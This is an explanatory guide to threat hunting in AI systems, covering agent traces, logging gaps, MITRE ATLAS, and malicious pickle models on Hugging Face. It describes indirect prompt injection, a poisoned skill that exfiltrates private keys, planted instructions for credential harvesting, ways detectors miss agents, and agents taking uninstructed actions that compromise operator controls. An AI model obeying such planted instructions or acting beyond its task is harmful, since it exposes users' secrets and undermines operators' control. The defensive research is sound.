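# Threat hunting in AI systems: agent baselines and anomalous model-repository and API activity

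## What is threat hunting, and what is there to hunt in an AI system?

Threat hunting is a deliberate search through an organisation's records for intruders or misuse that its existing alerts have missed. In *Introducing the PEAK Threat Hunting Framework*, Bianco defines it as "any manual or machine-assisted process" for finding security incidents that automated detection has missed. The practice is older than today's AI systems; Sqrrl, a framework Bianco helped write, appeared in 2015. Hunters search telemetry (the logs, traces and measurements that systems record about their own activity). Security teams usually collect it in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, where they can search logs from many sources.

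An organisation that builds or runs AI has assets that an ordinary company network lacks. It stores model files and training data, it may let outside programs query its models, and it may run agents, which are programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions for tools to carry out. Attackers have reasons to target each of these, and their attacks leave different traces from a conventional break-in.

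Most security monitoring relies on detection rules, which are standing queries that raise an alert whenever a specified pattern appears, such as ten failed log-ins on one account within a minute. Jack Naglieri, chief executive of the vendor Panther Security, writes in a commentary for SC Media that a rule repeatedly checks for a known pattern, while hunters ask questions whose answers nobody knew in advance. He adds that hunting uncovers insider abuse, slow use of stolen credentials and compromised suppliers more often than rules do. He gives no figures, but the reasoning is sound. Somebody has to know a pattern before writing a rule for it, and no existing rule would match someone using an employee's valid password in office hours to copy slightly more than usual.

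Hunting is expensive because it occupies the most experienced analysts. Naglieri says that most organisations run formal hunts a few times a year, if at all, and he proposes that AI agents hunt continuously instead. Splunk's *The PEAK Threat Hunting Framework* (2023) said that hunting is always human-driven and that it takes imagination beyond the technology of the time. The technology has changed a good deal since then, but Naglieri reports no test of his proposal, and his company has an interest in the answer.

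Hunters who find likely malicious activity pass it at once to the incident response team, which contains the damage, restores the systems and reports what happened. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published incident response practices for organisations that train and evaluate AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies grouped the practices under five headings: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They also defined a new category, the "SI control incident" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI), in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor any attacker instructed and so compromises the operator's controls. The definition excludes actions that an attacker induced, but hunters can seldom tell the difference before the investigation, because in both cases they may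 see only an agent doing something its task did not call for.

### Three kinds of hunt

Every hunt under PEAK ("Prepare, Execute, and Act with Knowledge") has three stages. Hunters first choose and research a subject and plan the work. They then gather, clean and analyse the data. Finally, they document the hunt, tell the people concerned and, where they can, turn what they learned into detection rules. Splunk treats better detection rules and newly discovered gaps in the records as the main results, and new incidents as a by-product. A hunt that finds no intruder can still succeed, provided the hunters are satisfied that they would have found one if there had been one.

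The classic kind starts from a hunting hypothesis, a testable statement of what an attacker may have done and what trace it would have left. Splunk's worked example begins with data theft, which is too broad to test. The hunters narrow it to the theft of financial data through DNS tunnelling, which hides data inside the look-ups that computers make to turn site names into network addresses. They then use a checklist called ABLE to specify the actor (if they suspect a particular one), the behaviour, the location and the evidence. Here the location is the finance department's machines and the edge of the network, and the evidence is unusually large or frequent look-ups, or look-ups of odd types, in the DNS logs. If the logs are complete and show no such look-ups, the hunters can reject the hypothesis for that period.

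A baseline hunt starts from a source of data, with no particular attack in mind. A baseline describes what is normal for one entity, and hunters compare new activity against it. Splunk recommends 30 to 90 days of records for most sources. The hunters list the important fields, summarise the values in each and look for outliers. If the values are categories, they can count how often each occurs and examine the rarest. If the values are numbers, they can compute a z-score, the distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation, and examine anything beyond two or three. Suppose employees download an average of 40 files a day from a company server, with a standard deviation of 10. Someone who downloads 75 has a z-score of 3.5. That person may be stealing files or preparing for an audit, and Splunk warns that alerts on everything abnormal will flood the analysts. Agents need more elaborate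 baselines because the order of their actions matters as well as the number.

In a model-assisted hunt, a statistical or machine-learning model produces the leads. This approach suits data in which many variables interact in ways that are hard to write as rules. For example, a team might train a classifier on web addresses already labelled malicious or harmless by others, run it on every address office computers contacted last month, and investigate the addresses that score highest. Splunk expects many such models to get a team about 80% of the way, with an analyst judging the rest.

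Bianco told a conference audience that hypothesis-based hunts are not enough, according to TechTarget's *Splunk details Sqrrl 'screw-ups' that hampered threat hunting*. This applies especially to AI systems, because a team that deployed its first agents six months ago has six months of records but few past incidents from which to form hypotheses.

### What attackers want from the four AI assets

Much of the vocabulary for attacks on AI comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the OECD's summary, the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the property they violate (availability, integrity or privacy) and by the attacker's access and knowledge. NIST (2026) released a new draft focused on agents on 9 November, open for comment until 18 December.

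A model repository is a store of versioned model files, public or internal, from which systems load models. A model file consists mostly of numbers, called weights, but some common formats can also carry instructions that run when a computer loads the file. Python's pickle format is the best-known example. An attacker who can add or replace a file in the repository may therefore be able to run code on every machine that loads it. Another attacker may only want to copy the weights, which are expensive to train and can be taken with read access alone. A subtler attack alters the weights so that the model misbehaves on certain inputs. Engineers cannot find such changes by reading the weights the way they would read a suspicious program's source code.

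Ordinary software follows instructions that programmers wrote, but a machine-learning model takes much of its behaviour from its training data, so anyone who can edit the dataset has some control over the model. In a poisoning attack, someone adds or changes examples so that the finished model errs in a way that suits the attacker. Poisoning is harder to hunt because its effects can appear months later. Bad examples may enter in March, training may follow in June and the odd behaviour may surface in August, when the log of who edited the data in March may no longer exist. Datasets can also hold personal or confidential records that a thief wants to steal.

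An inference API is the interface through which programs send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. An attacker here may be a paying customer. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists this kind of access as AML.T0040 in its public catalogue of AI attacks. According to CIRCL's copy of the entry, an adversary can use the interface legitimately to learn what kind of model lies behind it or to check that a planned attack works. In model extraction, the attacker steals the model by submitting a great many inputs, collecting the outputs and training an imitation on them. Each request is valid, so only the overall volume and pattern reveal the purpose. Stealing from an ordinary database, by contrast, usually requires reaching records that the account should never have opened.

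Agents differ again, because they act with permissions delegated by a person or an organisation. An agent might read a user's mail, search the company's documents and change customer records, each through a tool call (one request to a tool, with its name, arguments and response). Akamai's *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?* treats compromising an agent that has lasting access to document stores or a customer database as equivalent to compromising those systems themselves. An attacker can do this without stealing a password by using indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page, an e-mail or a shared document. The agent's language model receives that content in the same stream of text as the user's request, and it may carry out the hidden instructions with the user's permissions.

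The mail server or database logs the resulting actions under a principal (the identity recorded for an action) that is authorised to perform them. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop said that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents.

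### MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of things to look for

Hunters usually base their hypotheses on known attacker behaviour. For conventional networks, they draw on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of that behaviour. ATLAS is its counterpart for AI, and Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) describes it as a complement to ATT&CK. Both catalogues group techniques, the methods attackers use, under tactics, the aims those methods serve. The division between the two is becoming less clear, since version 20 of ATT&CK, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October, added its own AI-focused techniques. A hunter needs both in any case, because someone stealing model weights may well get in with an ordinary stolen password.

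ATLAS has grown quickly. Version 5.0.0, released in October 2025, had 15 tactics and 66 techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies in version 5.1.0, released a month later, and lists the February 2026 release as 5.4.0. Another update followed in April, and Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, announced a move to monthly releases. Any total soon goes out of date, so it helps to record which version a hunting hypothesis came from.

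Many of the additions concern agents. Zenity, which sells security for agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques. Version 5.0.0 introduced "Modify AI Agent Configuration" and "AI Agent Context Poisoning", which has separate entries for an agent's memory and for a conversation thread. The later entries that Akamai lists include "AI Agent Clickbait" (AML.T0100), which covers pages and documents that an attacker designs to steer an agent's decisions.

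The catalogue also helps a team decide what to hunt first. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) sets out three levels of maturity for a technique. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. A small team with only a week to hunt would sensibly begin with realized techniques. A team can also look for techniques that many attacks share, since one hunt can then cover several routes of attack. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID, 2026) mapped attacks on the open-source agent OpenClaw to ATLAS and identified the "chokepoint" techniques on which adversaries rely.

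"AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting" (AML.T0098), which Akamai dates to 2026, is on its own only a topic, like "theft of data" in Splunk's example. A company whose customer-support agent can search internal documents might turn it into this hypothesis: "In the past 30 days, instructions planted in a shared document have led the support agent to collect passwords or access keys through its search tool." The hypothesis doesn't need to name an actor, since anyone able to place a document in the store could have planted the instructions. The evidence would be searches for words such as "password" during unrelated tasks, search results that contain strings formatted like keys, and later use of one of those keys from an unfamiliar address. To refute the hypothesis, the hunters need a log of the arguments and results of every tool call for the full 30 days, not just the names of the tools.

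As a source of ideas, ATLAS is limited to what somebody has already seen or thought of, which is one more reason to hunt from baselines as well.

### How to read a detector's score

Claims about how well detection works are mostly based on recall, the share of real attacks that a detector finds, and the false-positive rate, the share of benign cases that it wrongly flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alert.

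Suppose a detector gives each of nine agent sessions a suspicion score between 0 and 1. (A session is the ordered sequence of an agent's steps on one task.) Four contain attacks and score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Five are benign and score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Alert above | Attacks found | Recall | Benign sessions flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
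| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random attack above a random benign case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four attacks and five benign sessions make 20 pairs. The attacks scored at 0.9 and 0.8 outscore all five benign sessions, the one at 0.6 outscores four, and the one at 0.3 outscores three. The attack scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Even with this AUROC, a company with 10,000 benign sessions a day would face 2,000 false alarms a day at the middle threshold.

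A detection score also applies only to the set of attacks it was measured on. Agent Threat Rules is an open collection of more than 400 detection rules for attacks on agents, and the figures in Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* (2026) show that recall can vary widely between sets. The rules caught 98.0% of one collection of jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its restrictions) gathered in the wild, 38.5% of a broader set from the same testing tool, and 0.0% of two academic sets, PromptBench and PromptInject. Every rule had passed its own tests. The rules match patterns in the wording, so an attacker can evade them by rephrasing the same request. Some of the other low scores matter less than they seem to. Recall on AdvBench was 1.3%, for example, but that set consists largely of plainly worded harmful requests, which contain no trick for a rule to match. Help Net Security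 gives no false-positive rates with these figures, which matters because a rule that flagged every input would reach 100% recall on every set.

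## Which records show what an AI system did, and what do they miss?

A hunter can test the hypothesis about the support agent only if someone turned on the right logging at least 30 days earlier. AI systems leave records at several layers, from the model repository down to the operating system of the machine where an agent runs. An action that stands out in one layer's records may not appear in another's.

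### What each layer records

If someone downloads a model's weights through the model repository, its audit log should record the identity that made the request, the file, the version and the time. But the files often sit in ordinary cloud storage, and a thief with a key to that storage can copy them without going through the repository. The copying would then appear only in the storage access log. To learn how the thief got the key, the hunter needs the cloud API log, which records administrative actions such as creating a key, widening a permission or turning off another log.

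Default logging settings differ between products, so hunters have to check them. For detecting theft, the most important setting is whether a log records reads as well as changes. Reads are far more numerous and cost more to store, but a thief may only read data without changing anything.

Model input and output logs hold prompts and answers, along with the key or user that sent each request. If an organisation rents its model, the provider may have a fuller copy of these logs and delete it on its own schedule. To record tool calls, a company can route its agents through a gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to external tools, and log every call there. The gateway can miss calls to MCP servers that run on the user's own machine. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains that the agent starts such a server itself and exchanges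 messages with it directly.

The machine's own records fill part of that gap. On Windows, Microsoft's Sysmon logs each new process and network connection. An administrator can also set it to log each DNS lookup, along with the process that made it.

| Record | Fields a hunter needs | Setting to check | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository audit log | Principal, action, file, version, time, source address | Downloads as well as uploads | Copies taken from the storage underneath |
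| Storage access log | Principal, file, operation, volume, source address | Reads of individual files | Why the principal read the file |
| Cloud API log | Principal, action, resource, result | Coverage of every account and region | Anything inside a prompt or a process |
| Model input and output log | Key or user, model version, prompt, output | Content, and the provider's retention period | What a tool did with the output |
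| Agent trace | Agent ID and version, session, tool, arguments, result | Message content | Whatever the tool's own subprocesses did |
| MCP gateway log | Agent, user, server, tool-call ID, arguments, result | Arguments and results | Calls to servers on the user's machine |
| Process records | Parent and child process, command line, user, time | Full command lines | The instruction that led to the command |
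| Network records | Process, destination name and address, volume, time | DNS look-ups | Encrypted content, and models running locally |

### Agent traces and the OpenTelemetry conventions

An agent trace records one session from request to result. It is made up of spans, each of which records one timed operation and links to the operation that caused it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry, has been developing a span format for generative AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines separate spans for creating an agent, invoking it, calling a model, running a tool and retrieving documents. One session of the support agent would produce an invocation span, with a span beneath it for each model call and each search.

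OpenTelemetry defines fields for the agent's ID, name and version, the conversation's ID, the model requested, the model that answered, and the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). It also defines fields for a tool call's ID and arguments and for the text of a search query.

Unless a team opts in, the records leave out the text of the conversation and the system instructions (the standing orders that a developer gives the model). The team may then see that the agent ran and how many tokens it used, but not the prompt that started the run. Software has to supply the conversation ID only when one is available. OpenTelemetry also warns that the field for the model's provider may be wrong, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models, and the software that fills in the field may not detect this. A hunter who suspects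 that somebody has redirected an agent's traffic should therefore check the server address as well.

The conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports no official release there as of 21 August. In May, the vendor Greptime (2026) judged the core concepts settled enough to build on, although field names might still change. Name changes matter to hunters because OpenTelemetry asks existing tools to keep emitting the older version unless someone opts in to the newer one. A SIEM may then receive the same fact under two names, and a search for one name will miss every agent that uses the other.

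### What the agent's own record leaves out

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes logging built into the agent's software from interception at the agent's boundary with tools, gateways or the operating system. Built-in logging has direct access to prompts and plans, but it usually stops at the tool call. If the agent runs a script, the built-in log contains the command and whatever the script printed.

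*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) observes the agent from the operating system instead. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records its network traffic and system calls, the requests a program makes to open a file, start another program or connect to a host. The recording covers every process the agent starts. In one ordinary run, the agent's record showed a single step of inline code that looked up seven article titles, while the system records showed 35 connections to the same bibliographic service.

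Their example attack uses a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. An attacker adds one line to a skill for checking citations, telling the agent to run a cache-refresh script before it reports. The script uploads the user's private keys to an outside host and then performs the expected check. The agent's record would show one command that finished successfully. The system calls would show an upload program opening the private key file and connecting to a host unrelated to the task.

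Bühler and colleagues tested their detector on five cases from an existing benchmark of malicious skills: data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. They ran each case five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The detector applied fixed rules to single system calls, such as reading a secret, changing files outside the agent's workspace or contacting an unlisted host. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the malicious instruction, and the rules caught 14 of those 18, a recall of 78%. The rules raised no alert in the other 32 runs, which were the 25 without the instruction and the 7 in which the agent did not carry out the attack.

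All four misses were in the backdoor case, where the script added an attacker's address to the settings of Git, the tool programmers use to store and share code, so that a later upload could go to the attacker. The change stayed inside the permitted workspace, and no upload followed during the run. A hunter would have to look for the altered setting, since no forbidden act had yet occurred. With one case per category and one agent program, the test is weak evidence about recall in general, but it does show a weakness in rules of this kind.

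System calls also don't show why an agent acted, so a hunter needs the agent's own record as well. In a separate study of harmless tasks, two of the researchers used summaries of the system records to judge whether the agent had strayed from its task, and checked the agent's own record whenever its intent was unclear. Recording the system calls did not slow the agent significantly, though ten runs per condition could have revealed only a large effect. Recording also requires control of the machine, which an organisation lacks when the agent runs in a provider's cloud.

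### Which agent did it?

An agent usually acts under a borrowed identity, so the log shows which credential was used but not which agent used it. If the agent uses the access token of the employee who started it, the storage log shows the employee reading the files that the agent read. The agent may instead use a service account (an account that belongs to a program), which dozens of agents may share.

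Agent traces solve only part of this attribution problem. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* observes that OpenTelemetry's agent fields identify the software that ran, but not who authorised it or under what limits. Wang and colleagues likewise treat permissions as separate information to log, because an agent's identity does not show what it was allowed to do.

Suppose Priya, who works in accounts, asks a reporting agent to summarise overdue invoices. The agent starts a helper agent to gather the files, and the helper calls a search tool through the company's MCP gateway. The tool reads the document store under the service account "svc-reports". The helper shuts down after 12 seconds. Three weeks later, a hunter notices that svc-reports read 412 files that morning, 60 of them from the payroll folder.

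| Event | What its own log would contain | Identifier to carry to the next log |
|---|---|---|
| Priya sends the request | Her user name, the conversation ID | Conversation ID |
| The reporting agent starts the helper | Both agents' IDs and versions | Helper's ID, linked to its parent's |
| The helper calls the search tool | Tool name and arguments | Tool-call ID |
| The gateway forwards the call | Server, credential, time | Tool-call ID, linked to a storage request ID |
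| The document store returns the files | svc-reports, file names, storage request ID | None |

The hunter starts from the storage request ID and finds the gateway entry that contains it. That entry also has the tool-call ID, which leads to the helper, then to the reporting agent, and then to Priya's conversation. If the gateway never recorded the storage request ID, the hunter has only the account name and the time. If three other agents also searched under svc-reports in the same second, the hunter can't tell from the logs which agent made which request. Giving each agent its own credential would help, because the storage log would then record a different principal for each.

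Even an unbroken chain of records does not establish that Priya, who asked about invoices, wanted the payroll files. The helper may have searched too broadly, or a document it read may have contained planted instructions. An investigator could tell which only from the tool-call arguments and the retrieved text.

Agents that run for only seconds are harder to investigate. Once an agent finishes, its temporary machine may be deleted, along with any logs that nobody copied elsewhere, and another program may take over its network address. The agent's ID in a surviving record is of little use unless somebody also kept its version, instructions and permissions. An agent that runs only once also has no past behaviour of its own to serve as a baseline.

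Sharif (2026), in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, proposes a record format that would preserve these links. Each event would carry the agent's ID, the ID of the environment that ran it, a sequence number and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous event's contents. If someone deleted an event, the gap in the sequence and the mismatched hash would both reveal it. When one agent started another, the parent would sign a record of what it had delegated. The proposal is a single-author draft from August 2026, not an adopted standard. Signatures would not stop an attacker who had stolen the signing key, so in that case Sharif relies on detecting that the agent is behaving unusually.

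Records of which process started which can also help attribute activity, though they can mislead. Canale and Soulis used an AI coding agent to run their tests of a detector. When a test program started an MCP server, the detector attributed the server to the coding agent, which was in fact its ancestor. To keep the agent out of the results, the researchers had to start each test through a short-lived launcher, which broke the chain of ancestry. Ordinary launchers on a company's machines would erase the same evidence.

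### Agents that nobody registered

These identifiers don't help with an agent that the organisation doesn't know about, because it sends no traces to the SIEM and has no known owner to ask. Hunting therefore starts with an inventory of models, datasets, agents, tools and the credentials they use. Without one, finding nothing suspicious in the agent traces clears only the registered agents. Canale and Soulis cite one vendor's finding that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed, in a sample of nearly 10,000 developer environments. The same vendor reports that security teams see about a third of their organisation's AI tools. Vendors of discovery tools have an interest in such figures, but the installations are easy to miss because an employee can write a 40-line script without approval.

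Canale and Soulis also argue that unapproved tools can multiply, because agents build scripts and automations, some of which call models and build more. Their model of the stock of such tools is:

next month's stock = (1 − δ + σφ) × this month's stock + ρA

Here δ is the share of tools that the organisation retires or users abandon each month, φ is the share that are themselves agentic, and σ is the number of new tools that each agentic one creates in a month. A is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent, and each of them creates ρ tools a month. The number of tools grows exponentially once σφ exceeds δ. With the researchers' illustrative values, σφ is 0.10, so retiring 5% a month lets the number grow without limit, while retiring 15% holds it at ten tools per employee. The researchers know of no measurement of σ, so we can't tell whether a real company is above the threshold.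 Whatever the values, a company must find a tool before it can deliberately retire it.

An AI agent is hard to detect by behaviour alone, because ordinary software can also keep a connection to a remote service and run commands in between. For any agent, Canale and Soulis describe a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. The two start the same processes and make connections at the same times. A detector that considers only this behaviour must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the twin. To separate them, it needs the name of the software or of the remote service.

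The argument holds when an agent and an automated program are identical, but in practice they are not. Canale and Soulis accept that a more complex detector might use the timing of a model's streamed answer, or the short gap between an answer and the next command. They tested two much simpler rules. One flags a script-running program, such as Python, that has an encrypted web connection and has started a shell (a program that executes typed commands). The other flags any program that meets both conditions.

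The researchers ran 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that were not agents, and nine benign workloads five times on one Windows laptop. Three of the benign workloads were twins, which ran the agents' scripts against services such as the public index of Python packages. The first rule found nine of the 12 agents and the second found ten. Both rules also flagged all three twins and a routine software installation, so each raised four false alarms among the nine benign workloads.

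Canale and Soulis's own tool, Agent Detector, first checks whether a program is talking to a known AI service and then whether it runs commands. It flagged none of the benign workloads and found all 12 agents in most of the five runs, or 11 of 12 when they repeated the bench with administrator rights. These results are flattering because the researchers had corrected two of the tool's rules after seeing them fail on the same bench, and because each scan came within seconds of the agent's start. They say the bench is too small to rank detectors.

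The scanning tool's main weakness was timing. The researchers built an agent that called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection between calls. They scanned for it 40 times at random moments and missed it 25 times. In normal use, the tool scans only once an hour. It also missed an agent that ran for five seconds and exited before the scan. Windows' own history, read with administrator rights, showed that Python had run, but on a developer's laptop that is almost no evidence of an agent.

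A connection can also become unidentifiable while it is still open. Many AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector checks the machine's temporary record of recent DNS look-ups to find which name an address was used for. Those records lasted at most one minute for OpenAI and five minutes for the other services tested. An agent that keeps a connection open for an hour is therefore recognisable only in the first few minutes. Anthropic publishes addresses reserved for its own service, and connections to those stayed identifiable. The detector missed agents that used an unlisted intermediary or ran inside a virtual machine on the laptop.

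Continuous records would catch some of these cases. Canale and Soulis suggest a Sysmon rule for any process that looks up the name of an AI service and then starts a shell, though they did not test it. The rule would miss agents that are installed but idle, although their configuration files can still reveal them. Commercial products leave many such traces. On the researchers' laptop, the coding agent Claude Code left all six kinds they looked for, including its installation folder and history, while the home-made agent left a connection and a shell.

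An early version of the detector found almost nothing in the DNS memory, which its reports attributed to a lack of administrator rights. A run with those rights also found nothing, and the cause was an error in how the tool looked up names. Before treating an empty log as evidence that nothing happened, a team can perform a harmless action that should be logged and check that it appears.

### The price of keeping the content

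A hunter cannot test some hypotheses, including the one about the support agent, without message content, regardless of how much that content improves a detector's accuracy. But a full record of prompts, tool arguments and results also contains whatever customers and employees typed, and may include the passwords the hunter is worried about. If the support agent retrieves a document with an access key in it, full logging copies that key into the SIEM. This makes the log worth stealing, and more people may be able to read the key there than could open the original document.

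Filters can mask some secrets before storage. Agent Detector removes access keys in known formats and passwords embedded in web addresses, and it never reads prompts or conversations. A filter that relies on known formats will miss secrets written in ordinary language, such as "the door code is the year we moved here". Removing too much can also delete evidence.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits employers to collecting the personal data their purpose requires, and even sparse records can exceed that over time. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their hourly findings, which contain no content, add up to a timeline of when each employee works with an agent. In their reading, an employer would normally justify the monitoring by its legitimate interest in securing its systems, because employees can rarely refuse consent freely. They add that the employer should expect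 to carry out a formal impact assessment. In France, a company with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council before it introduces such monitoring.

The hardest of these choices for hunters is how long to keep records. A team can keep identifiers, times and file names for a year and message content for 30 days, and let only a few investigators open the content. If the team discovers data poisoning after five months, it can still trace which agent edited the dataset, but not the instruction the agent was following.

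## Which signs in a model repository point to tampering or theft?

Hunters search a model repository's records for signs that a harmful or altered model has come in or that valuable weights have been copied out. To find a harmful or altered model, they can check each file against an exact record of what it should contain. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so they have to look for unusual read activity to detect theft.

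### Why loading some models runs code

A developer shares a model by saving it to a file, and the user's computer rebuilds the model from that file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the file formats into data-based and code-based ones. A data-based format such as safetensors has a fixed layout for names, dimensions and numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, and the format cannot express instructions.

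A pickle file contains a list of steps for rebuilding Python objects, which the loader carries out in order. A step can import a function already installed on the machine and call it with inputs from the file. Many legitimate models need such steps to rebuild their more complicated parts, but an attacker can use them to call the function that runs operating-system commands. The command then runs with the permissions of whoever opened the file, before the model receives any input.

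Pickle files are still too common to be suspicious in themselves. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%), whose publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Other formats can carry code too. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe Lambda layers, small custom functions that developers can embed in models made with the Keras library. Newer versions of Keras have a safe mode that blocks these layers, but Keras still loads the vulnerable code if the file comes from an older version, so updating the library is not enough protection.

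Some loaders block any function outside an approved list, which is safer but also keeps some harmless models from loading. PickleBall, a research loader of this kind, stopped all 84 malicious files in its test set but failed to load 51 of the 252 benign ones.

### Hashes, pinned revisions and signatures

A file's hash changes if even one bit of the file changes, so a team that records the hash of every model it approves has an exact baseline and doesn't need to choose a threshold. To hunt for tampering, the team recomputes the hash of each model in use and compares it with the approved list. It should keep that list outside the repository, since an intruder who can replace a model may also be able to replace the hash displayed beside it.

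Software often requests a public model by name and receives whatever the publisher uploaded last. Pinning a revision makes the software request one exact snapshot, so a later upload cannot reach the company's machines unless someone changes the pin. Hunters can search configuration files for programs that still request the latest version.

A hash shows only that a file is unchanged, while a signature also links it to its maker. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that signs models of any format and size, and OpenSSF (the Open Source Security Foundation) has since turned its signature format into a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing. The publisher's tool hashes every file in the model and signs the list of hashes. To verify the model, the user names the expected signer, and the program checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares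 them with the signed ones. Publishers who sign through Sigstore, a public signing service, also leave an entry in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. Publishers who watch this log can notice signatures that somebody else made in their name.

According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the project's documentation, a successful signature check shows that nobody has tampered with the model since training. It does not prove that the model is harmless, because a malicious publisher can sign malware and an honest one can unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data.

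Signatures also stop applying when a team converts a model, for example by storing its numbers at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The conversion legitimately changes every hash. But Smith and Ingram cite research in which this kind of conversion activates hidden behaviour, so a team shouldn't accept converted files without checking them. It can record who converted the model, which approved file they started from and the hash of the result.

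### Signs of a harmful or altered model

Most of the signs below have an ordinary explanation, and hunters need a second record to decide between the two.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The file changes but the version name stays the same | The publisher corrected a setting or saved the file again | The uploader's account of the change, and a comparison of the old and new weights |
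| A pickle file or script appears beside safetensors files | Older software needs it | The functions it calls and their inputs |
| The publisher's name now belongs to a different account | A merger, or the transfer of a project | The signing identity, and the hash of the pinned revision |
| The file is far smaller than the model it claims to hold | The upload failed, or the file is only an add-on | The size of the published original |
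| Loading starts a shell or opens a network connection | A library compiles code or fetches a missing file | The command line, the destination and the data sent |

Programs usually find a public model by an address made of the publisher's name and the model's name. If a publisher closes its account and the site lets someone else register the name, existing programs will, unchanged, download the new owner's files from the same address. Checking the files against a pinned hash would expose the substitution.

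Smith and Ingram describe a related attack from late 2022 on PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The attackers uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to the public index of Python packages. PyTorch's test builds relied on a genuine component with the same name, but the standard installation tool installed the public copy instead. The malicious package collected user names, environment variables and files from the victim's home folder, and sent them out.

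A loading process is harder to judge because even a normal one produces so much activity. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, note that one call to load a model can generate thousands of system calls from the framework and surrounding software. A harmless load may read processor details or connect to the internet to download weights. In one earlier study that flagged suspicious calls without accounting for this normal activity, 84% of the flagged models were false positives.

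Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, runs each model in an isolated process and links every system call to the model operation that caused it. It raises an alert only for connected events, such as the process reading a private key, connecting to an outside host and sending roughly as many bytes as it had just read. Hunters without such a tool can search process records for shells started by a program that loads models. On a server that only answers requests, a shell should be rare enough to investigate every time, though it is much weaker evidence of an attack on a researcher's laptop.

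### Malicious models found in 2026

Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all from Hugging Face, where they had scanned 105,000, or about one in 2,600. They identified two of the 41 as real-world malware, so some of the others may have been tests or demonstrations.

The first of the two posed as a version of the language model Qwen2, which would need about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kB. Loading the file started a shell and connected it to an outside host, which would let the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The model was downloaded 108 times over three days before ModelShield flagged it. None of the site's own scanners had flagged it. The attacker had packed the file in an old PyTorch format that scanners handle poorly. Comparing the file's size with the model's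 description would have raised suspicion without anyone opening the file.

The second posed as a LoRA, a small add-on that adapts an existing model, so its size was less suspicious. When loaded, it ran commands to identify the user and the machine, read the list of local accounts and collected environment variables, which often contain access keys. It sent all this to four outside addresses over ordinary encrypted web connections. The destinations alone might not have looked odd in a network log. The log would have been more useful if it also named the process that made the connections, since an add-on has no need to connect to outside addresses while loading.

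Ali and Case kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164. One had 126 downloads within an hour of upload, so a weekly hunt would often come too late to prevent the first infections. Hunters could still find out which of the company's machines had downloaded the file.

Isolated tests also have to include using the model, because 19 of the original 41 models caused harm only when someone used them. A test that only loaded the file would have missed those 19.

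### How many of a scanner's warnings are real?

Static scanners inspect a model file without running it, usually by comparing the functions it calls with lists of dangerous or permitted ones. Ali and Case ran four of them on the 41 malicious models. ModelScan caught 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. The comparison favours ModelShield, because the 41 are the models it had found.

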